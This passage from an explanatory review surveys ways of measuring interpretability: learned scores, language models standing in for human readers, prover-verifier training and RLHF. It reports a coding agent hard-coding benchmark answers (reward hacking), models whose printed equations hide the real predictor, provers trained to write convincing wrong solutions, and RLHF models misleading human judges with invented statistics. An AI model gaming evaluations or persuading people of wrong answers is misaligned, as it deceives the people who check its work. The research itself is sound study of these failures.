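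To use people's time well, ML-PIE collects feedback on the formulas whose scores are least certain. It estimates this uncertainty by scoring each formula ten times, switching off a random quarter of the network's units each time, and measuring how much the scores vary. Before the user's first click, the network trains on 100 random examples ranked by the 2020 formula.

The team tested ML-PIE with 61 engineering students, who completed 49 runs on Boston house prices and 45 on German credit decisions. A run took about ten minutes. The screen showed the size of each formula, which may have encouraged people to choose the shorter one.

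The team then used each student's network to rank about 9,000 formulas. They compared the rankings using a distance that is 0 for identical orders, 1 on average for unrelated ones and 1.5 for opposite ones. In a list of ten formulas, swapping two adjacent formulas gives a distance of 0.06.

| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One student and another | 0.13 |
| A student and the 2020 formula | 0.20 |
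| A student and size | 0.25 |

On average, the students agreed with each other more than with either general measure, and they were closer to the 2020 formula than to size. This gives the survey's weights modest independent support, though the head start will have pulled every network towards them. Some pairs of students disagreed much more than average, but part of that may be noise, since two networks trained on different answers from the same person would also differ.

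At the end of each run, the students compared formulas from their own search with equally accurate ones from searches that used the 2020 formula or minimised size, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference among the simpler formulas. Among the more complicated ones, they preferred their own to those found with the 2020 formula by about 15% for house prices and 10% for credit. They also preferred their own to the size-minimised ones by 20% for house prices, but for credit they preferred the size-minimised ones by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues point out that the credit formulas were mostly plain sums and differences, which left little for a subtler measure to improve.

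The students gave their opinions of the formulas but did not have to use them. They also had no information about what the variables meant, so a formula that combined crime rates with room numbers in an absurd way would look no worse to them than a sensible one.

A 2024 follow-up by Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, replaced the six counts with descriptions that could also work for other kinds of model, and tested the system with 42 students. The results were less encouraging. When the students had given little feedback, they tended to prefer formulas from a predefined set to the ones tailored to them.

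Simulated users help to explain why. The team gave each one a known rule for judging formulas and measured how quickly the network learned it. When formulas were described only by counts of their parts, the network learned simple rules quickly but could not represent a rule that depended on an operation's position. With a description of every position, it could represent such a rule but needed far more answers. Asking about the most uncertain formulas became better than asking about random ones only after 200 to 400 answers, and only about half of the runs in the 2021 study collected at least 100.

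### Matching an explanation to its task

A learned measure still gives one number per model, but the earlier experiments found that difficulty also depends on the question asked. Another approach is to find out which properties of an explanation help with each task, then produce explanations with those properties.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared three properties of explanations that give each input feature a weight. The properties were sparsity, faithfulness (here, how closely the weights reproduce the model's output for similar inputs) and robustness (how little the weights change between similar inputs).

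These properties can conflict. For example, the graph of a model whose output is x + 2 sin x is a rising line with waves on it. At x = π the slope is −1, so a faithful explanation of that point gives a downward slope. But if x increases by 10 from there, the output rises by about 11. A robust explanation leaves out the waves and gives the upward trend, which makes it less accurate near that point but more useful for predicting the effect of a large change.

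Testing every property on every task would take too many people, so the team's method, XAIsim2real, starts with simulated users. Each one is a decision tree that learns a task from ten examples. The tree has at most two levels of questions, because the team assumed that people would not learn deeper logic in one session. One version adds up the effects of only the two largest weights, to represent someone short of time or attention. The team ran 18 combinations of task, model and simulated user, and chose four in which the type of explanation made a clear difference.

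It then gave people the same tasks, again in stories about aliens. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. They answered 30 questions each, with a median of ten people per combination of task and explanation.

Faithful explanations were best for checking whether a decision had used a forbidden feature, as the simulation had predicted. This makes sense because a sparse explanation can leave out a feature with a small effect. Robust explanations did best on questions about what would happen if an input changed, although among all participants their only significant advantage was over sparse ones. The simulation also predicted that sparse explanations would help people work out the model's output under time pressure, but none of the predicted differences in that condition was significant among all participants.

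With all participants included, 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted were significant, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 were significant. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only about five people per group, chosen by the same scores that were then compared.

Robust explanations predicted good performance on the "what if" questions, but this seems to be partly because people ignored them. Some participants who did well said they had worked out the pattern from the training examples instead. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that robust explanations were easier to ignore because they stayed the same from case to case.

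Once someone has chosen the properties, a computer can optimise them directly. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, write each property as a loss and minimise a weighted sum:

λ₁ × (faithfulness loss) + λ₂ × (robustness loss) + λ₃ × (complexity loss) + …

For example, suppose a model has one input feature and its slope is 1 for one case and 3 for another. The explanations are two numbers, w₁ and w₂, and the computer minimises

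(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 3)² + λ(w₁ − w₂)².

With λ = 0, the explanations are 1 and 3, which are perfectly faithful. With λ = 0.5, they are 1.5 and 2.5. As λ grows, both approach 2, so the explanation becomes the same for both cases and slightly wrong for each.

Popular explanation methods have settings meant to control this balance, but they don't do so reliably. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the model's slopes over a neighbourhood around the input. On a cubic function, enlarging the neighbourhood made the explanations less faithful but no more robust by the measure Tadesse and colleagues used. Their own method could produce the whole range of trade-offs for most of the functions they tried, though it is slow for some properties.

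The experiments compared the explanations by their losses and did not involve readers. The method can produce an explanation with a chosen balance of properties, but someone still has to find out which balance helps people. The main evidence on that so far comes from small studies such as the one with aliens. The choice of definition for each property matters too. Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 100 mathematical definitions of such properties, including at least 23 of robustness.

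### Is a learned measure just another proxy?

The 2020 formula is still a proxy, but unlike size, it has weights determined by people's answers. It also comes with an estimate of how well it predicts answers it was not fitted to, which most proxies lack. The paper does not report how well size alone predicts the same answers, which would be the obvious comparison.

Using the measure as an objective is riskier than using it to describe formulas, because a search can exploit whatever it leaves out. These two formulas both have a size of 11 and five arithmetic operations, so they both score 74.4:

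- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆
- x₁ / (x₂ + x₃ / (x₄ + x₅ / x₆))

It is easy to see that raising x₆ raises the sum, but it takes several steps to see that raising it lowers the fraction when all the values are positive. If the fraction predicts slightly better, the search will select it, and its interpretability score will be no lower than the sum's. Similarly, the formula that predicted a child's age from height and weight would get the same score if its puzzling minus sign were a plus.

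The weights are also uncertain for formulas unlike those in the survey. The 2020 search could use exponentials and logarithms, which the survey did not include, and it allowed formulas with up to 100 parts, far larger than the survey's typical ones. A sum of 40 different variables would score 43.8, about the same as the chain of sines and cosines, but the respondents never saw more than four variables. The weights have no meaning for a decision tree, so researchers would need a new survey.

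ML-PIE reduces this problem by asking users about formulas the search is currently producing. If the search starts producing nested fractions, the user will see some and can reject them. This only helps if the network's inputs distinguish those fractions from simpler formulas, but its six counts are identical for the sum and the fraction above. More answers cannot correct a measure that lacks the relevant feature, so the choice of counts matters as much as the number of respondents.

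Researchers have done little to test whether one measure can serve different readers. The 2020 team did not fit separate measures for experts and novices, because it had too few respondents and their levels of expertise were unevenly spread. The students who tried ML-PIE largely agreed with each other, but they were all studying engineering. A measure for a nurse who last saw a cosine at school might need to penalise cosines much more heavily, while a physicist might find a familiar wave equation easier to understand than a long sum.

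The evidence favours a measure for a group of similar readers over one for each person, at least when people have only a few minutes to answer questions. Personal measures helped little in ML-PIE and did worse than predefined ones in the follow-up, and the personalised bike-rental models described earlier did not help people find better insights. The 2020 weights could still be a useful starting point for a new group. In tests with simulated users, they made the network more accurate at first, but a network that started without them did equally well after 20 to 25 answers. A hospital that wanted formulas its nurses could follow would therefore lose little by surveying the nurses instead of starting from the 2020 weights.

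## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

A language model can answer the questions in a survey of nurses in seconds for a fraction of a cent, so it could score every candidate in a search. Researchers already use language models to score descriptions of parts of neural networks, and some use them in place of people to test whole models and explanations. This approach is called automated simulatability, and it measures how well a language model can predict another model's output after reading about that model.

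### Designing models for a language model to read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used a language model's answers to guide a search, much as Lage and colleagues had used people's response times. They expect AI agents to do more and more data analysis, so they wanted models that agents can read. They gave a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, a file containing a simple method for predicting a number from a table of features. The agent then repeated four steps:

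1. Rewrite the method.
2. Train it on 65 data sets and measure its errors on examples kept back from training.
3. Train it on small artificial data sets, print each resulting model as text, and have a language model answer questions from the text alone.
4. Record both scores and try another idea.

The team wrote 200 questions. The agent could see 43 of them, and the team held back the other 157 for a final check. In one example, the data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, and a fitted linear model prints

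y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

The language model might have to predict the output when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0 (the correct answer is 5.97). Other questions are about which features matter, how the output changes with an input, or which input would produce a given output. The score is the share of questions that the language model, usually GPT-4o, answers correctly.

GPT-4o's accuracy, like people's, varied greatly with the task. Across all the models, it named the most important feature 97% of the time, but it predicted the output of models with twelve active features only 24% of the time.

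Nine runs produced 467 working models, which the team compared with 16 existing methods. It ranked all 483 by their errors on each data set, averaged the ranks, and divided by 483, so lower is better. TabPFN, a neural network built for tables, had a rank of 0.16 but a score of only 0.17 on the held-back questions. One of the new models, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and a score of 0.71. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, but its rank was 0.60 or worse. HingeEBM therefore seemed to be nearly as accurate as the black box and as readable as a linear equation. (Ranks show which model had smaller errors but not how much smaller, so the real gap in accuracy could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.)

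The new models also helped agents on BLADE, a more realistic benchmark. In it, agents answer research questions about 13 data sets, and GPT-4o scores their analyses out of 10 by comparing them with experts' work.

| Agent | Usual tools | With the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
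| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The agents improved much less when a prompt with the same wording pointed them to existing packages of interpretable models, so the gain did not come simply from recommending a package. The strongest agent gained least, partly because it had less room to improve. Agents built on newer models may therefore benefit less than these four did.

### Does the choice of language model matter?

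Singh and colleagues repeated the test on 41 models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as readers in place of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-5.4's and 0.85 with Claude Haiku 4.5's, where 1 would be perfect, so the ranking of the 41 models depends only partly on which language model reads them.

The scores themselves changed more. Under GPT-5.4, HingeEBM scored 50%, and TabPFN fell to almost zero. The team found that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information. GPT-4o guessed instead and was sometimes right, so some of its scores reflect luck.

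The team also ran a whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, which favoured different models, many of them variants of linear regression. The best scored between 0.71 and 0.73 for readability, compared with 0.69 for ordinary linear regression, so the search found little improvement with a stricter reader. It did find models that matched or slightly beat linear regression on both accuracy and readability.

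### Answers copied into the text

The prompt prohibited the coding agent from writing out answers to the questions without building a model, but some of its models contained written-out answers anyway. These models scored well on the 43 visible questions and much worse on the 157 others, and the team often found answers to the visible questions in their printed text. This reward hacking was most common in the run where Codex had the highest reasoning-effort setting.

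The held-back questions exposed this because the copied answers didn't help with them. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets of questions correlated at 0.65. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the team had already removed the models whose two scores disagreed most. Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions from the agent in future.

### An equation that leaves out part of the model

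The printed text can also describe a different model from the one making the predictions, and held-back questions are less effective against this problem. HingeEBM, for example, has two stages. The first adds up "hinges", terms such as max(0, x₂ − t) that stay at zero up to a threshold t and then rise in a straight line, which lets the model's graph bend. If enough of a pattern remains in the first stage's errors, the second stage trains an explainable boosting machine to correct them. The prediction is the sum of both stages, but the printed text leaves out the second.

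The text also simplifies the first stage by giving each feature a single slope. Suppose the first stage contains 0.3x₂ + 1.2 max(0, x₂). The slope is 0.3 when x₂ is negative and 1.5 when it is positive. The text combines the two terms into 1.5x₂, which is correct only when x₂ is positive.

Singh and colleagues show what this does in an example with artificial data, generated from

y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂) + noise,

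where f(x₂) is 1.5x₂ for positive values and 0.3x₂ otherwise. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190.

With x₀ and x₁ at zero, the two compare as follows:

| x₂ | Printed equation | Function that generated the data |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.19 | −0.60 |
| −1 | −1.65 | −0.30 |
| 0 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

The equation is accurate for positive values but badly wrong for negative ones, where a reader would overestimate the effect of x₂ about fivefold. The team describes the coefficient of 1.54 as an approximate average effect, but the average of 1.5 and 0.3 is 0.9. The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", although HingeEBM uses a different method.

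The full model probably predicts about −0.6 at x₂ = −2, since the team reports that the model's hidden part captures the bend. If so, someone who checked that prediction against the equation would mistake the equation's large error for the model's.

Other models found by the search have a similar design. The table shows seven of the ten that the team selected for its software package.

| Model | Rank | Score | Part missing from the text |
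|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | A second model that corrects errors |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 0.71 | A blend of tree-based and linear models |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | A random forest that corrects errors |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | A large set of decision trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 0.76 | None described |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | None described |
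| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | None described |

At least four of the five most accurate models in the package rely on something the reader cannot see. The five less accurate ones apparently do not, though some of them also simplify curves in the text. Much of the apparent success in avoiding the trade-off between accuracy and readability therefore comes from measuring the accuracy of one model and the readability of another. The search still made some progress without hidden parts, because SparseSignedBasisPursuit beat linear regression on both accuracy and readability.

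### Why did the tests let this pass?

Singh and colleagues present the separation of text and predictor as a design pattern and do not count it as reward hacking. But if the score is supposed to show that a reader can predict what the model will do, an equation for a different function can earn points it doesn't deserve. The design of the tests suggests several explanations, though these are inferences that the team did not test:

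- **The two scores use different data.** Accuracy comes from the 65 data sets and readability from the artificial ones. Neither score compares the text with the model's predictions on the 65 data sets.
- **Many of the artificial data sets are simple.** If the data follow a straight line, the printed equation is accurate and the hidden model has little to correct.
- **A question can miss the faulty region.** In the example above, a question about x₂ = 2 would not reveal the problem, but a question about x₂ = −2 would. HingeEBM did get 29% of the held-back questions wrong, and some of those errors may have this cause.
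- **Some answers come from the data.** The team marks some questions against the function that generated the data instead of the fitted model, so a text can pass by describing the data well even if it misdescribes the model.

DualPathSparseSymbolic and TeacherStudentRuleSpline may have a further loophole. The team mentions their hidden models only when describing "batch" predictions, meaning predictions for many cases at once. If the code uses the printed equation for single cases, a question about one case would compare the equation with itself. It isn't clear from the descriptions alone whether the code does this.

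A faithfulness test could close most of these gaps without a language model. The agent would have to print each model in a form that a computer can run. The computer would then calculate predictions from the printed text for every test example in the 65 data sets, and reject the model if they differed too much, on average, from its own predictions. Alternatively, the computer could measure accuracy using only the printed version. Hidden corrections would then not improve the measured accuracy, so the search would not favour models that contain them.

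An explanation would have to pass the reading test and also be faithful, since neither is enough alone. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a printout of all a network's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a person. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output.

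### Readers that don't need the explanation

The questions in AGENTIC-IMODELS are about artificial data, so a language model can't answer them from general knowledge. It is harder to prevent a language model from using general knowledge when the model being explained classifies ordinary text.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations list the concepts that influence the classifier. A language model reads about the task, studies examples of the classifier's predictions with explanations, and then predicts the classifier's output for new texts. It gets no explanations for the new texts, because they could give away the answer. The team ran 24,560 versions of this test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7 in total, whereas Lage's team had estimated that a single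 search with crowd workers would cost about $1,000.

Some of the same researchers later found serious problems with the method. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with new data and other kinds of explanation. In one condition, the language model saw only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. It still scored above 0.7 on several data sets.

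This is higher than a reader could get by always giving the true answer. The team had chosen test cases so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, which means that a perfect reader of biographies would match the classifier only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a reader that matched all the classifier's correct predictions would also have to match 40% of its errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

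Presumably the same texts mislead both models. For example, a surgeon's biography that mostly describes general medical training could lead both to answer "physician".

Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four language models and lowered them for the fourth. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. To help readers recognise dentists, one method listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as signs against the profession. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of classes that included dentists. The team hypothesises that the language models mostly classify the text themselves and make little use of the explanation. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

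ConSim tried to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, so that an example labelled "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it scored higher than every real method of extracting concepts. Removing the word "surgeon" would not be enough, because a synonym would also reveal the label's meaning.

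The team makes several recommendations for future tests:

- include more cases that the classifier gets wrong, since these show what is particular to it;
- include an explanation that only gives away the class, and check that real explanations beat it;
- use several language models, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each;
- repeat the test enough times to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance;
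- choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The results give some support to the last recommendation, because explanations helped most on a data set with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The study used fairly small language models, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they may also be better at solving the task without them.

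A related experiment shows how an explanation can help for the wrong reason. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how other language models would answer questions about a passage. Showing it the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3 had written for one question raised its accuracy on Llama-3's next answer by 24 percentage points, and on two other models' answers by an average of 18 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model, and the rest from information specific to Llama-3.

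### Do people and language models give the same answers?

Early comparisons were encouraging. In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues showed people and language models an AI system's answer to a question, with its explanation, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. If the system answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, for example, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The team measured how well the predictions agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, with a kappa of 0.49 compared with 0.50.

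That result applies to a narrow task. To reduce disagreement, the team told participants to judge only whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and required them to pass a test first. On a second task, predicting which of two replies an AI system would prefer, GPT-4 again matched people about as well as they matched each other, but both agreement scores were below 0.3, so people disagreed too much for GPT-4 to be a very reliable stand-in.

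*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier user study with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, though some models matched them more closely than others.

A later experiment found a much larger difference between human and language-model readers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two language-model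 readers and 30 for the weaker. A researcher who tested only language models would have overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

These gains are not perfectly comparable. The language models' averages cover explanations from three AI systems, while people saw only GPT-4's. The language models could also decline to answer for lack of information, which seems to have counted as an error, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. But a direct comparison on the questions that people answered also shows weak agreement. The language model made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

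*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five user studies to see whether the models would rank explanations in the same order as people had. Agreement is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Purpose of the explanations | Average agreement | Models with positive agreement |
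|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone to watch a film | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
| Teaching someone a rule | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Helping someone use an AI system's advice | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Helping someone improve a model | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
| Suggesting how to get a rejected loan approved | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The average agreement over all five was 0.65, with individual models ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer models did not always agree more with people. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, and Claude 4.8 Opus nearly reversed people's order in the study on improving a model, with an agreement of −0.50.

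These averages are less impressive than they look, because three of the studies compared only three explanations. Three explanations can be ranked in six orders, and three of those have an agreement of 0.5 or 1 with the human order, so a model that ranked at random would get a positive result half the time. The positive results from nearly all the models are better evidence, although models trained on similar text may share the same biases. The comparison also treats the human rankings as exact, even though some of the differences between explanations in the original studies were small.

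### When is a language model good enough?

A language model's scores can be quite different from people's and still put explanations in the right order. Kenny and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the language model's errors in estimating people's average scores for two explanations, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be those average scores. The order is correct if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|.

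When a language model stands in for people to compare explanations, the size of its errors matters less than whether they are similar for both explanations. In the original teaching study, people who saw one kind of explanation got 63.6% of the answers right, and people who saw another got 61.4%. If a language model scores 10 points higher than people with the first and 11 points higher with the second, it gets 73.6% and 72.4%, which keeps the order the same. If it scores 13 points higher with the second, it gets 74.4%, which reverses the order.

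Language models are therefore most reliable for comparing explanations that differ greatly and affect people very differently. But a search for an interpretable model often has to compare hundreds of similar candidates with nearly equal scores. It also tends to select candidates whose scores are too high, since an overestimate makes a candidate more likely to win. So the agreement in these five studies probably overstates how well a language model would choose among the top candidates.

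Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside existing measures and testing the most promising explanations on people. Poché's team similarly described the language models in ConSim as an approximation that could justify later studies with people. No such study exists yet for the models in AGENTIC-IMODELS. Singh and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for people, and leave the question to future research.

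## Can language models be trained to write answers people can check?

A language model can act as the reader both while another model is being trained and when the finished model is tested. Researchers in this area try to make a model's written solutions legible, meaning easy for a reader to follow and check, while the network itself remains a black box. A legible solution doesn't have to show how the network found the answer, just as a textbook proof leaves out the mathematician's failed attempts.

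### What happens when only the answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded a solution if its final answer was right, regardless of the text before it.

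OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training made a model much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it started to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training they were largely unintelligible. People then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower with the trained model's solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

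### How prover-verifier training works

Kirchner and colleagues instead base part of the reward on a weaker model's score. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The team hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

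The method needs problems with known answers. The team added 100,000 generated problems to an existing collection and used half of the total to train each model. Training then runs in rounds:

1. **Train the verifier.** It receives correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. **Train the prover.** The prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, the best reward goes to correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it goes to incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
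3. **Start again with harder examples.** The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models restart from their original weights.

In the sneaky role, the model writes solutions with mistakes that are hard to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. The arithmetic is correct, but the first step uses the question's multiplier for the father, 5, instead of the one for Shawna, 3.

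To calculate the reward, the computer takes several solutions to one problem and subtracts their average verifier score from each score. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets the difference, as a reward if it suits the role and as a penalty if it doesn't. Here is an example with an average score of 2:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
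|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the wrong solution that scored 2.5 loses less than the correct one that scored 1. The team chose this reward deliberately. When it tried one that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, and the team suspects the verifier could then use that difference to tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

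Ideally, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions, a property called completeness. The verifier should also reject every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write, which is called soundness. Kirchner and colleagues proved that both properties hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and neither side can gain by changing its own. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, so it doesn't guarantee either property for real networks.

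The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. The team did not tune every size separately, so the useful range may be wider than it appeared in these runs.

### Did the solutions become easier for people to check?

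In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds per solution. Over successive rounds they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as they had judged solutions from the model before this training, which wrote in a style learned from human solutions but solved far fewer problems. The method therefore kept solutions legible as the model solved more problems, but didn't make them more legible than at the start.

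The comparison has some limitations. In each round, the team left out about a third of the problems because it could not find both a correct and an incorrect solution to them. The team could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

People also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, which would suggest that what fools a small model can also fool a person. But this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

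All of this evidence comes from simple maths. The method could in principle work for any subject with known answers and reasons that people can put into words. It is less suited to tasks like recognising a face, which people do easily but find very hard to justify in writing.

### Does legibility have to cost accuracy?

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suspected that their own design had made it too large, because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggested having a separate model convince the verifier.

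Kim and Lee trained a solver for correct answers, left it unchanged, and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator has helpful and sneaky roles as before, but in the helpful role it must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
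| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary method may have done unusually badly here, because its prover had no space to reason before writing its proof. They used small models from 2023 and 2024. They did not test the translations on people, and observed only that the text became shorter and better structured.

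Another problem is that the translator's training checks only whether its final answer matches the solver's. The translator could therefore write a sound argument that has nothing to do with how the solver reached its answer, just as the printed equations differed from the model making the predictions.

Other researchers have kept one model and changed its reward. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and give an extra reward if another model can continue from there to the right answer. This has improved models' abilities, but the effect on legibility is unknown. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a reward for correctness with one for output that a second model cannot distinguish from human work. When fixing bugs, their model performed as well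 as models trained for correctness alone and made smaller changes to the code. Smaller changes give a programmer less to review, though size is again only a proxy for how easy a change is to check.

These results suggest that much of the original loss in accuracy came from how the training was designed. Researchers still need to repeat the 45-second test with people checking solutions from one of the newer methods.

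### Training for approval

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the answer was right. When the verifier was small or early in training, the prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored highly, and its accuracy fell below 20%. This is reward hacking, and it could also happen when people give the scores.

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People judge or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. The team trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using two reward models, one specific to the task and one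 based on general preferences. They rewarded another model for writing programs that passed two easy tests, because they had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

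| Task | Wrong judgements, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

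The experiments on stories have serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

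Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward experiment with full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text. They did not repeat the tests on people.

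*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long text, and points out that common training software also shortens inputs. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice.

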